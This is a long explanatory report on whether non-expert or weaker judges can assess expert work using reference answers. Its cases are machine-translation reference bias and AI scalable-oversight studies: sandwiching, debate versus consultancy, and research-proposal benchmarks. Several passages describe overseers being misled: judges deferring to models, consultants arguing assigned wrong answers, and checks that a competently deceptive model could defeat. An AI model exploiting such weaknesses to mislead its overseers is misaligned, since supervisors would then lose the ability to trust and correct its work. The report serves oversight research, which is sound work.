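# How well non-experts can judge expert work when they hold an expert's answer

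## What it means to judge work against an expert's answer

A person who reads no Chinese can still grade an English translation from Chinese by comparing it with a professional translator's version of the same text. Researchers have often evaluated machine translation this way, because graders then need only one language. *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) gives an example from a collection of Chinese news. A translation system produced "But all this is beyond the control of you." One professional wrote "But all this is beyond your control", and a grader who has that version can see that the machine got the meaning right and the English slightly wrong. Another professional wrote "However, not everything is up to you to decide." A grader who has only this version sees "not everything" where the machine has "all", and cannot tell from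 the English alone whether the machine made a mistake, chose another fair wording or came closer to the original than the professional did. Fomicheva and Specia regard both professional versions as carrying the same message, but they had a literal rendering of the Chinese to go by.

Many others are in that grader's position. Exam markers who don't know the subject work from an official solution, jurors hear engineers testify, and AI models grade other models' answers against a key. Each has some expert help in judging work they could not have done, and the question is when that help is enough.

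In this report, the judge is the person or AI model that assesses a piece of work, and is always less capable at the task than whoever did it. An exemplar is a trusted expert's work that the judge receives as a standard. Teachers use the word more narrowly. The Teaching Professor's *Learning from Exemplars* quotes a definition that covers only "carefully chosen samples of student work". The source is the material the work had to be faithful to, such as the Chinese text behind a translation or the article behind a summary.

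An exemplar is different from a source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an AI assistant that had to find the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. An AI judge read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong with it. When given the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot, which it could not have discovered from the reply alone.

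### Why the question matters for supervising AI

Developers train AI models partly on judgments of the models' output, so a model can learn the judge's mistakes. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check unaided, and the term also covers proposed methods for addressing it.

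Definitions of scalable oversight differ in emphasis. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus on the difficulty of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills the task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents their definition alongside one from 2016, which focuses on how to make a limited amount of human oversight sufficient.

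Expert answers seem most useful where expert oversight is scarce. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider fields where only a few people can supervise well, or where assessing a single output properly takes too long. If a less skilled judge could do the job using those experts' answers, the experts could oversee much more work. Expert answers seem less useful where the work is hard to judge, because a judge who relies on one is limited by the expert's ability, which an AI system may already exceed. *REBEAL* (2026), for example, starts from the claim that human reference translations are no longer the best available. Researchers have also studied judges with no expert input, in what they call sandwiching experiments.

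In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude devised and tested their own methods for a training problem and did far better than two human researchers. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them, and that the models' ideas could eventually become much harder to verify. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

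### Forms of expert help

A reference is an exemplar that answers the same question as the work, such as a professional's translation of the same Chinese sentence, so the judge can compare the two directly. A model solution is a reference that also shows the working, which lets the judge check the method as well as the result. This helps when the candidate used the same method, but if the candidate used a different and equally valid one, the two solutions may match only in the final answer.

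A rubric, or mark scheme, is a written list of what earns or loses credit. The expert has already done some of the generalising, but in words, and words for quality tend to be most useful to people who already know what they refer to. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, collected more than fifty published criteria for written composition and asked what exactly one of them, "flair", meant.

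A graded example is a different piece of work with the expert's verdict on it. It shows the standard in use, so it is less vague than a rubric. But the judge has to apply the standard to a new question, and one example is a poor basis for that. Sadler argues that a single example cannot convey a standard, because students need several to learn that equally good work can take different forms. With more criteria, there are more ways to reach a given quality, so more examples are needed. He advises combining examples with written descriptions.

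The last form of help is the expert's opinion on the case itself. When a surgeon testifies that an operation went wrong, the surgeon has already made the comparison, and the juror has to decide how far to believe the conclusion. This takes a different skill from spotting discrepancies, and it gets harder when another surgeon testifies to the opposite.

Different kinds of expert help should be assessed separately. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had AI models mark physics work with no help, with official solutions, with false solutions and with graded examples. Official solutions brought the models' marks on structured questions closer to the human marks. Graded examples brought the models' average essay mark close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays still bore little resemblance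 to the human markers' ranking.

### What a judge has to do with an exemplar

A judge who has an expert's answer has to understand it, find where the work differs from it, and decide whether each difference is an error, an equally good alternative or an improvement. Sadler, writing about students learning to assess themselves, describes grading as holding a concept of the standard and then comparing the work with it. The second and third steps here split his comparison in two, because noticing a difference and knowing what it means can take very different amounts of expertise.

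The translation grader reads English, so they can easily understand the exemplar. Someone with a model proof in a branch of mathematics they never studied will find it hard to follow, and a judge who cannot follow the exemplar can only match words and symbols between it and the work.

Finding the differences between a candidate's answer and an expert's depends on knowing what counts as the same. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether two problems in classical mechanics would have similar solutions. Novices judged mainly by surface features and experts mainly by underlying structure, although surface similarity also misled the experts. A novice marker comparing two solutions would presumably have the same trouble, and see a difference where a candidate has applied the same principle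 in unfamiliar notation.

An expert's answer may not help a non-expert decide what a difference means, because it shows one right answer but not how far others can depart from it and still be right. Sadler observes that when a technical drawing specifies a product tightly enough, perfect makers would all produce more or less the same object, so a difference is very probably a fault. Where design is part of the task, as in writing or architecture, quite different pieces can deserve the same mark. Sadler holds that judgments of such work do not reduce to a formula that a non-expert could apply. Competent judges choose which criteria matter for each piece, and they know when breaking a rule is justified. They learned this from many earlier cases, and a newcomer cannot learn it from one good answer.

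Judges don't always need expertise. If a summary gives a different date from the reference, anyone with the article can look the date up. If a program differs from the expert's program, the judge can run both. Ordinary knowledge is enough to settle some differences, and checking the source sometimes settles harder ones. But a judge may not know which differences need expertise. *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999) argues that people who lack a skill often lack the ability to notice that they lack it. In its four studies, the weakest performers on tests of humour, grammar and logic grossly overestimated how well they had done, and students who were poor at grammar also graded other people's grammar less accurately. Having an expert's answer might well make judges more confident without making them more skilled.

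### A simple model

How much damage does it do if the judge never gets as far as deciding what the differences mean? Take a judge who accepts whatever resembles the exemplar closely enough and rejects the rest. Let *c* be the share of sound work that this judge accepts, and *m* the share of faulty work that the judge accepts by mistake. The judge then catches 1 − *m* of the faulty work. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

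balanced accuracy = (*c* + 1 − *m*) / 2

A judge who accepts everything has *c* = 1 and *m* = 1 and scores 0.5, the same as a judge who tosses a coin. Ordinary accuracy would give that judge 0.9 if nine pieces in ten were sound. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the balanced measure for choosing AI judges partly because it does not change with the proportion of faulty work in the test set.

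The numbers below are made up. They illustrate the mechanism, and nobody fitted them to data.

| Situation | *c* | *m* | Balanced accuracy | *c* − *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Many right answers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| Faulty work that imitates the exemplar | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.45 |

When a task has one right answer, work that resembles the expert's answer is nearly always correct, so a judge with no understanding can do very well by checking for resemblance. When there are many right answers, a judge who does this rejects 60% of the sound work because it differs from the expert's. When the work imitates the expert's answer, the judge accepts the sound work but also half the faulty work, which has the same vocabulary and layout but is wrong in substance. Both errors are forms of reference bias, the tendency to score work by its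 likeness to one reference instead of by its quality. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) likewise counts both undeserved credit for similarity and undeserved penalties for divergence as reference bias.

The scores of 0.675 and 0.725 are close, but the errors harm different people. Capable translators lose marks when good answers vary, while the client gets a bad translation and a favourable report on it when bad answers imitate the expert's. Adding references should raise *c* where good answers vary, because a good translation has more chances to resemble one of them, but it does nothing against imitation and might make it worse.

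The last column of the table matters for anyone who uses a judge to compare two AI systems. Collot and colleagues show that a judge shrinks the true difference between two systems, multiplying it by a fixed factor that is *c* − *m* in the notation here. If one system produces faulty work 20 percentage points more often than another, the judge will report a gap of 18 points where there is one right answer, 7 where there are many, and 9 where faulty work imitates the exemplar.

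Even that assumes the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, and imitating the exemplar can make them differ. Suppose 20% of system A's work is faulty, and the judge accepts only 5% of those faulty pieces (*m* = 0.05) because they don't look like the exemplar. System B's work is faulty 40% of the time, but its faulty pieces do look like the exemplar, so the judge accepts half of them (*m* = 0.50). If the judge accepts 95% of sound work from both systems (*c* = 0.95), the acceptance rate is 77% for A (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) and also 77% for B (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50), even though B's work is faulty twice as often.

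Real judges are less simple than this model. Yeadon and colleagues found that false solutions made AI markers less accurate, which suggests that the markers do defer to the solutions they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found something close to the opposite in question answering: when the reference contradicted what an AI judge had learned in training, the judge tended to rely on its own knowledge. This can help when the reference is wrong, but it can defeat the purpose of supplying a good one. The model also covers only acceptance and rejection. When judges give marks on a scale, researchers have to check the order of the marks as well as the average. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 but receive those marks in reverse order. The average and spread are exactly right, even though the worst essay gets the highest mark.

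### What a study has to compare

If judges with an exemplar reach a balanced accuracy of 0.80, that alone is little evidence that the exemplar helped, because they might have reached 0.80 without it. The first requirement is therefore to have the same judges, or equivalent ones, assess the same work without an exemplar.

A study also needs to test the same judge with the source. Kumar and colleagues ran one AI judge with neither reference nor source, with each alone, and with both together. On questions with a single correct answer, it scored 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the supporting knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. They point out that part of the last score is mechanical, because a correct answer under review repeats the reference. On sentences from news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, it scored 0.565 with neither, 0.769 with the article and 0.552 with a reference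 summary. Because the judge did well with the article, its low score with the reference summary can't be explained by the task being too hard for it.

The remaining comparison is with an expert judge. Bowman and colleagues treat expert evaluation as the upper bound on the quality of supervision, and without it we can't tell whether a score of 0.80 is poor or about as good as anyone gets. Experts also disagree among themselves, and where they disagree a lot, there is little consensus for a novice to match. A study that scores both experts and novices without the exemplar can report how much of the gap between them the exemplar closes. If novices score 0.60 without it and 0.75 with it, and experts score 0.90, the exemplar has closed half the gap. Ye and Benton score their training methods on the same principle, using a measure called "performance gap recovered" from a 2024 paper by Burns and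 colleagues.

When an expert with the source judges better than a novice with a reference, the reason may be the expertise, access to the source, or both. The graders who worked from English references for Fomicheva and Specia were professional translators or researchers with degrees in relevant subjects. If they misjudged "not everything", knowing English better would not have helped them, and only a separate group of graders who could read the Chinese could have shown whether they had.

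## Non-expert judges with no expert answer

A judge without an expert's answer can still reason, look things up and question whoever did the work. If that is nearly enough to judge the work well, an expert's answer can add little. Most of the people who have measured how well such judges perform are AI oversight researchers. They study this because they expect to supervise work for which no expert's answer exists.

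### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic experiment in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model, without asking the experts for help or using anything they have already written. The experts only check the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues give Cotra's example, in which people with no clinical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. If they could do this reliably, their method might also work on problems too hard for any expert to check.

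The design of sandwiching therefore rules out giving non-experts an expert's answer. Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, in a simplified form, using two sets of four-option questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws largely on practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI model and then another 100 alone.

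| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Using the model closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. Both percentages are rough, because the expert score for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the people who set the expert score for QuALITY had no time limit.

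Some features of the experiment probably made the result look better than it was. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group of five because that person had scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and had beaten the model. The design requires people who are worse than the model, but these exclusions also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. That feedback would not be available for questions nobody can answer. The feedback may not have mattered much, since participants improved by an average of only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of their work.

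The participants also became overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, a larger increase than in their accuracy. Even when the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Deferring to the model

Participants said they had tested the model by asking it for separate facts before the full question, putting each option to it as a true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see if it would contradict itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the transcripts and suspect that the MMLU result has a simpler explanation, which is that people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't. Conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, and those that led to a wrong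 answer averaged 5.6. People did best when they asked the model nothing. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This evidence is indirect, because people may have talked longer about harder questions.

A rough calculation gives the score this strategy could have produced. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess among the four options. The 57.2% they scored alone then implies that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answer to every other question, and the model was right on 57.2% of those too, they would score about 76%. The participants actually scored 75.4%. The assumptions are crude, and the close match is partly luck. But people could have got this score without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer.

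The strategy works only while people have knowledge that the model lacks. As models improve, that advantage shrinks, and a person who follows the strategy ends up approving whatever the model produces. QuALITY is different because nobody knew the stories beforehand. Participants asked the model for quotations and checked them by searching the story, which they could understand well enough to use.

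Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects that people would know little about. They gave 192 people two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people have learned. Each person answered four questions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. The instructions recommended the cross-examination techniques from the earlier experiment. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

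Half the participants first read arguments that the model wrote for both options. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the experiment was too small to show that the arguments improved accuracy overall. They did clearly better on the questions that the model had got wrong, because they deferred to it less. Their probability estimates were slightly worse on average, though. The model was right three times out of four, so deferring to it was a decent strategy.

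In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Participants in those 40 cases were doing real oversight, but they depended on the model being inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues point out that this technique would probably fail against a model that was competently deceptive or consistently mistaken.

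The main study by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, earning at least $840 for completing them. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were usually right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also had a list of six points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For one Lojban translation, the list included looking up the exact meaning of the word "klaku". People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

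We can learn very little about the judges from accuracy figures like these. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have an accuracy of 75% but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The participants' confidence is more informative. It moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But their confidence in a wrong answer rose when they read it, and rose again after they researched it. If the research had helped them separate right answers from wrong ones, it should on average have lowered their confidence in the wrong ones.

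Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant noted finding nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer, and concluded that the AI must be right. That is reasonable for someone who would recognise an objection on seeing it, but a person with no legal training can read the exception that decides a case without noticing that it matters. GPT-4's suggestions did little to fix this. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

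### Debate and consultancy

If judges struggle to find objections themselves, another AI model could find them. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, like opposing experts in court. The method depends on true arguments being easier to defend than false ones. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the model the wrong answer half the time.

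Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy in 2024 with the QuALITY stories, which the debaters could read and the judges could not. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time, against 60% with no help, and weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time, against 48%. In consultancy, as the consultants became more capable, judges agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong, so the judges became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weak AI models as judges across a wider range of tasks and again found that debate beat consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an earlier study by Michael and colleagues found the same. When the consultants in that study were human, many of the judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

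Standard consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, however. The consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers to it will be right half the time. Deferring to a model that tries to answer correctly usually works much better. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and a matching form of debate. In this comparison, debate had no consistent advantage overall. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model's preferred answer was wrong and worse when it was right. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people both sides. As of the 2026 conference version of their paper, they knew of no public test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

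A more recent paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), comes closer to how developers would use debate in training. A stronger model gives an answer, a critic challenges it, and the weaker judge's verdict becomes the stronger model's reward. The comparison with consultancy is fairer because nobody has to argue for an assigned answer. The paper concludes in favour of debate.

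It is unclear how long such an advantage would last. The same paper cites 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. But the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger, so a good result with one pair of models may not carry over to the next pair.

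*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tries to address this problem with mathematical guarantees for a process in which a person checks a model's claims one at a time. The guarantees depend on two error rates that whoever uses the method must supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Nobody knows these rates for a non-expert in an unfamiliar field.

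### Missing information and missing skill

The judges in the story experiments were competent readers who did badly alone because they hadn't seen the story. With enough time to read it, they could have answered most of the questions. A debater can help such a judge a great deal by quoting the right passage. The freelancers working on the law of evidence, by contrast, could find the relevant rules online but couldn't tell how the rules applied.

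Debate seems to help more when the judge lacks information than when the judge has it but doesn't understand it. When Kenton and colleagues compared debate with letting the judge answer directly, debate was better on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed. This is a reason for caution about Khan's 88%, because the supervisor of a very capable AI system may have all the relevant material and still not understand it.

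In 2024, a team at New York University tried to test the effect of missing skill directly. They hired five people who had never programmed and showed them a short function, an input and two possible outputs. The judges had to say which output the function would produce. A programmer could have worked out the answer from what was on the screen. AI models argued for the answers in debates or consultancies, and the judges could also search the web.

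The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, before abandoning the design. On easy questions, the models couldn't argue well enough for the wrong output. On harder questions, they made too many mistakes even when defending the right one. Claude 3 Opus, used in the second pilot, also refused to help if it detected that the instructions required misleading someone. As a result, judges did well even in consultancy, where a skilled liar should have fooled them about half the time. The team concluded that they hadn't created the situation they wanted to study, and did not treat the outcome as evidence against debate. Current models can argue about code far better, so the experiment may be worth repeating. The judges' limited use of their search engine would matter in any repeat, since they visited fewer than one website per question on average.

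Two-option questions also do not show whether a judge who chose the right answer understood what was wrong with the other one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al., 2025) is a collection of long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts confirmed that some of the solutions were correct and marked the specific errors in others, so a researcher can check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the real error or objected to something harmless.

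The collection also helps researchers set up experiments with a realistic gap in ability. A model that is poor at finding errors in a subject can act as the judge, and a model that is good at it can act as the system under supervision. On some of the tasks, human experts did better than the best models available at the time, which gave researchers a more reliable standard for checking both models. In these experiments, the researcher keeps the expert's marks and the judge works without them.

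### Judging research proposals

Every question so far had a correct answer, but much of the work people want AI models to judge does not. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores. The model must pick the proposal that this researcher scored higher.

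The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would manage 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance and the order of the other models means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill on those tests doesn't seem to carry over to judging proposals.

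Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The models relied on something easy to see, a little like the physics novices who sorted problems by their surface features. Examples of the experts' own preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used these examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

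The human figure of 77% also needs some care, because the benchmark covers the cases on which experts are most likely to agree and leaves out most of the hard ones. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments they had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap in scores. Many disagreements came from different expectations about whether a technique would work or different views of what makes research valuable. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal.

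The researchers averaged only ten minutes per proposal, spending 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each batch of 15. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

AI models do much better at a related task in which they can see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed AI research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a second model ran and reported on. Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a wide uncertainty range (1.15 to 4.37). A model that chooses a poor experiment in TasteVal can learn from the result and try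 something else, whereas a model comparing two proposals in TASTE has only the text. The two benchmarks also cover different research, and their best scores come from different models, so feedback may be only part of the explanation.

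## Readers grading translations from a language they cannot read

Machine-translation researchers have long given their judges an expert's answer, which the judges described so far didn't have. They hold public contests in which teams enter translation systems and people score the output, often by comparing it with a professional's translation of the same text. Many of these judges are monolingual, meaning they can't read the original.

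### Direct Assessment

Most judges at the main machine translation contest, now the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), used to be researchers who had entered systems themselves, and they slightly favoured their own. They ranked five translations at a time, and often contradicted each other and their own earlier rankings. Organisers who wanted outside judges had trouble finding enough people who read both languages well.

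Comparing the output with a reference solved the recruitment problem. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) give further reasons for using a reference in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Judging from the source alone is slower and harder. Bilingual judges also vary in how well they know the foreign language, which could make their scores less consistent. Showing crowd workers both the source and the reference would probably not help, since they can complete the task without the source and are likely to ignore it or use it unevenly.

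Direct Assessment, a scoring method that lets readers grade translations from a language they cannot read, became WMT's standard in 2017 (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018, *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*). Judges see one machine translation at a time, in black, below a professional's translation in grey. They move a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agree that the black text expresses the meaning of the grey text.

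Crowd workers earn very little for this, and some click at random. To catch them, the organisers plant damaged copies of some translations, with a phrase missing, and discard the work of anyone who doesn't reliably score the damaged copies lower. In an early trial with Spanish and English, only about half of the judgments of meaning survived this check. Judges also differ in severity, so the organisers convert each score into a distance from that judge's own average:

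*z* = (score − judge's average score) / judge's standard deviation

A lenient judge might average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and a harsh one 40 with a standard deviation of 20. An 80 from the lenient judge and a 60 from the harsh one would then both become *z* = 1. The organisers score each translation by averaging at least 15 of these standardised judgments.

These precautions deal with careless or harsh judges, but they can't correct a misleading reference. If fifteen careful people compare a good translation with the same odd reference, they may all mark it down. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores can be almost perfectly repeatable and still share a bias.

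Earlier research had nevertheless cited consistency as an argument for monolingual judges. In *How do Humans Evaluate Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Abdelali and colleagues (2015) had ten judges who couldn't read Spanish and ten bilingual judges score Spanish-to-English translations while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. When judges had only the reference translation for comparison, a monolingual judge's score typically differed from the group's average for that translation by 14.1 points out of 100, against 16.8 for a bilingual judge. The monolingual judges took longer, about 23 seconds against 17, and spent 74% of that time on the reference. When the screen also showed the Spanish source, they spent 63% of their time looking at it, though they said they couldn't understand it, and their scores became slightly less consistent.

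Guzmán and colleagues recommend monolingual judges who see only the translation and the reference. But judges can agree and still be wrong, as two people would if they both scored translations by counting the words each translation shared with the reference.

### Four references for the same hundred sentences

Fomicheva and Specia tested whether changing the reference would change the scores. They took 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, each with four references by different teams of professional translators. All four teams followed the same guidelines, which stressed faithfulness to the Chinese. Twenty native English speakers, in four groups of five, scored all 100 translations, and each group used a different reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Another five judges, who could read Chinese, scored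 the same translations against the source.

The average score ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 depending on the reference. The table shows these averages beside the results for the earlier example, "But all this is beyond the control of you."

| Reference | Its version of the sentence | Average score for this sentence | Average score for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 | 1.98 |
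| 2 | However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 | 2.34 |
| 3 | However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 | 2.56 |
| 4 | But you can't choose that. | 2.8 | 2.74 |

The group with reference 1 gave the lowest scores overall but the highest score for this sentence, so the result can't be due to some groups grading more harshly than others. The group probably scored this sentence higher because reference 1 is almost identical to the machine's version.

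The judges who gave low scores weren't necessarily careless. Those with reference 3 had to compare the machine's "all" with the reference's "not everything". They were asked about the reference's meaning, so marking the machine down for this difference was a correct answer. But the resulting score is too low as a judgment of the translation, because the Chinese means "all", as the machine wrote.

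Fomicheva and Specia's main evidence was how often judges agreed, which they measured with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of judges with the same reference had an average kappa of 0.197, and pairs with different references had 0.163. Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.373 and 0.330. The bilingual judges had a kappa of 0.190, so they agreed no more than monolingual judges who shared a reference. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases judges, and that people should judge translations against the source unless the task allows very few correct versions.

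Fomicheva and Specia picked, from a collection of 919 sentences, the 100 whose scores on an automatic measure of word overlap varied most with the reference. This is a sensible way to look for the reference's effect on judges, but it probably makes that effect larger than it would be on ordinary sentences. However, the judges were language professionals who lacked only a knowledge of Chinese, and less careful readers might depend on the reference more.

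The bias may also depend partly on practice. The gap in agreement was smallest in the middle of the task, between the 40th and 60th sentences. Fomicheva and Specia suggest that judges recognise a paraphrase best once they know the task but before they tire, and they recommend training and shorter sessions.

### The statistical objections

Ma and colleagues reanalysed the same data and concluded that it showed no evidence of reference bias. Their first objection was to the confidence intervals around the two kappas. Fomicheva and Specia had treated the gap of 0.034 as significant because these intervals didn't overlap. Their procedure resembled bootstrapping, in which a researcher draws many random samples from the data, calculates the average for each, and sees how much the averages vary. Ma and colleagues found four departures from the standard method:

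- The intervals covered much less of the distribution than the 99% stated in the paper. When Ma and colleagues calculated even 95% intervals correctly, they overlapped.
- The released code drew only 50 samples (the paper says 100), whereas 1,000 is typical.
- The code drew pairs of judges without replacement, so the same pair could not appear twice in a sample.
- Each sample contained 20 pairs, although there were 40 pairs with the same reference and 150 with different ones.

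With all four corrected, the intervals still overlapped. This doesn't prove there was no difference, since two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the gap between the averages is significant. But the data may be weaker than even the corrected intervals suggest, because the same 20 people make up all 190 pairs, so one eccentric judge affects 19 of them.

Ma and colleagues also objected to comparing only the average kappas, so they compared individual pairs of judges. The kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a pair who shared a reference and a pair who didn't, and in 12% of comparisons between pairs from the same category. Sharing a reference therefore seemed to make almost no difference. But this test could easily miss a small general drop in agreement, because each pair's kappa is based on only 100 sentences.

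Ma and colleagues' last objection was that the gap between the groups' average scores might come partly or entirely from differences between individual judges. The highest and lowest group averages were 0.76 points apart, but judges who had the same reference also differed, by as much as 0.97 points in one group.

This comparison is uneven because an average of five people's scores varies much less than one person's. Within the four groups, the gap between the most lenient and the harshest judge ranged from 0.55 to 0.97 points. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that if the references had made no difference and judges had been grouped at random, the four group averages would typically have fallen within about 0.3 points of each other. A gap of 0.76 would then occur by chance in only about one experiment in a hundred, so the choice of reference probably changed the general level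 of the scores.

A change in the general level of scores would do little harm in a contest, because the organisers can compare every system's output with the same references. A reference does harm when it raises the scores of some translations and lowers those of others, because a worse system can then rank above a better one. Agreement between judges is a poor measure of this effect, especially when agreement is as low as it was here, and Ma and colleagues designed their own experiment to test for it more directly.

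### The crowd-sourced experiment

Ma and colleagues looked for both forms of reference bias, undeserved credit and undeserved penalties. To find them, they needed a fairer score for each translation, so they hired professional translators to correct the machine's output from the source text without seeing any reference. A corrected version should differ from the machine's only where the machine was wrong, so a judge comparing the two has few harmless differences to mistake for errors.

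Crowd workers then scored each translation by Direct Assessment, once against an ordinary reference and once against the corrected version. Ma and colleagues used 70 English-to-Spanish translations and the same 100 Chinese-to-English translations, for which they chose one of the four references at random. Each score combined at least 15 judgments, as in ordinary Direct Assessment.

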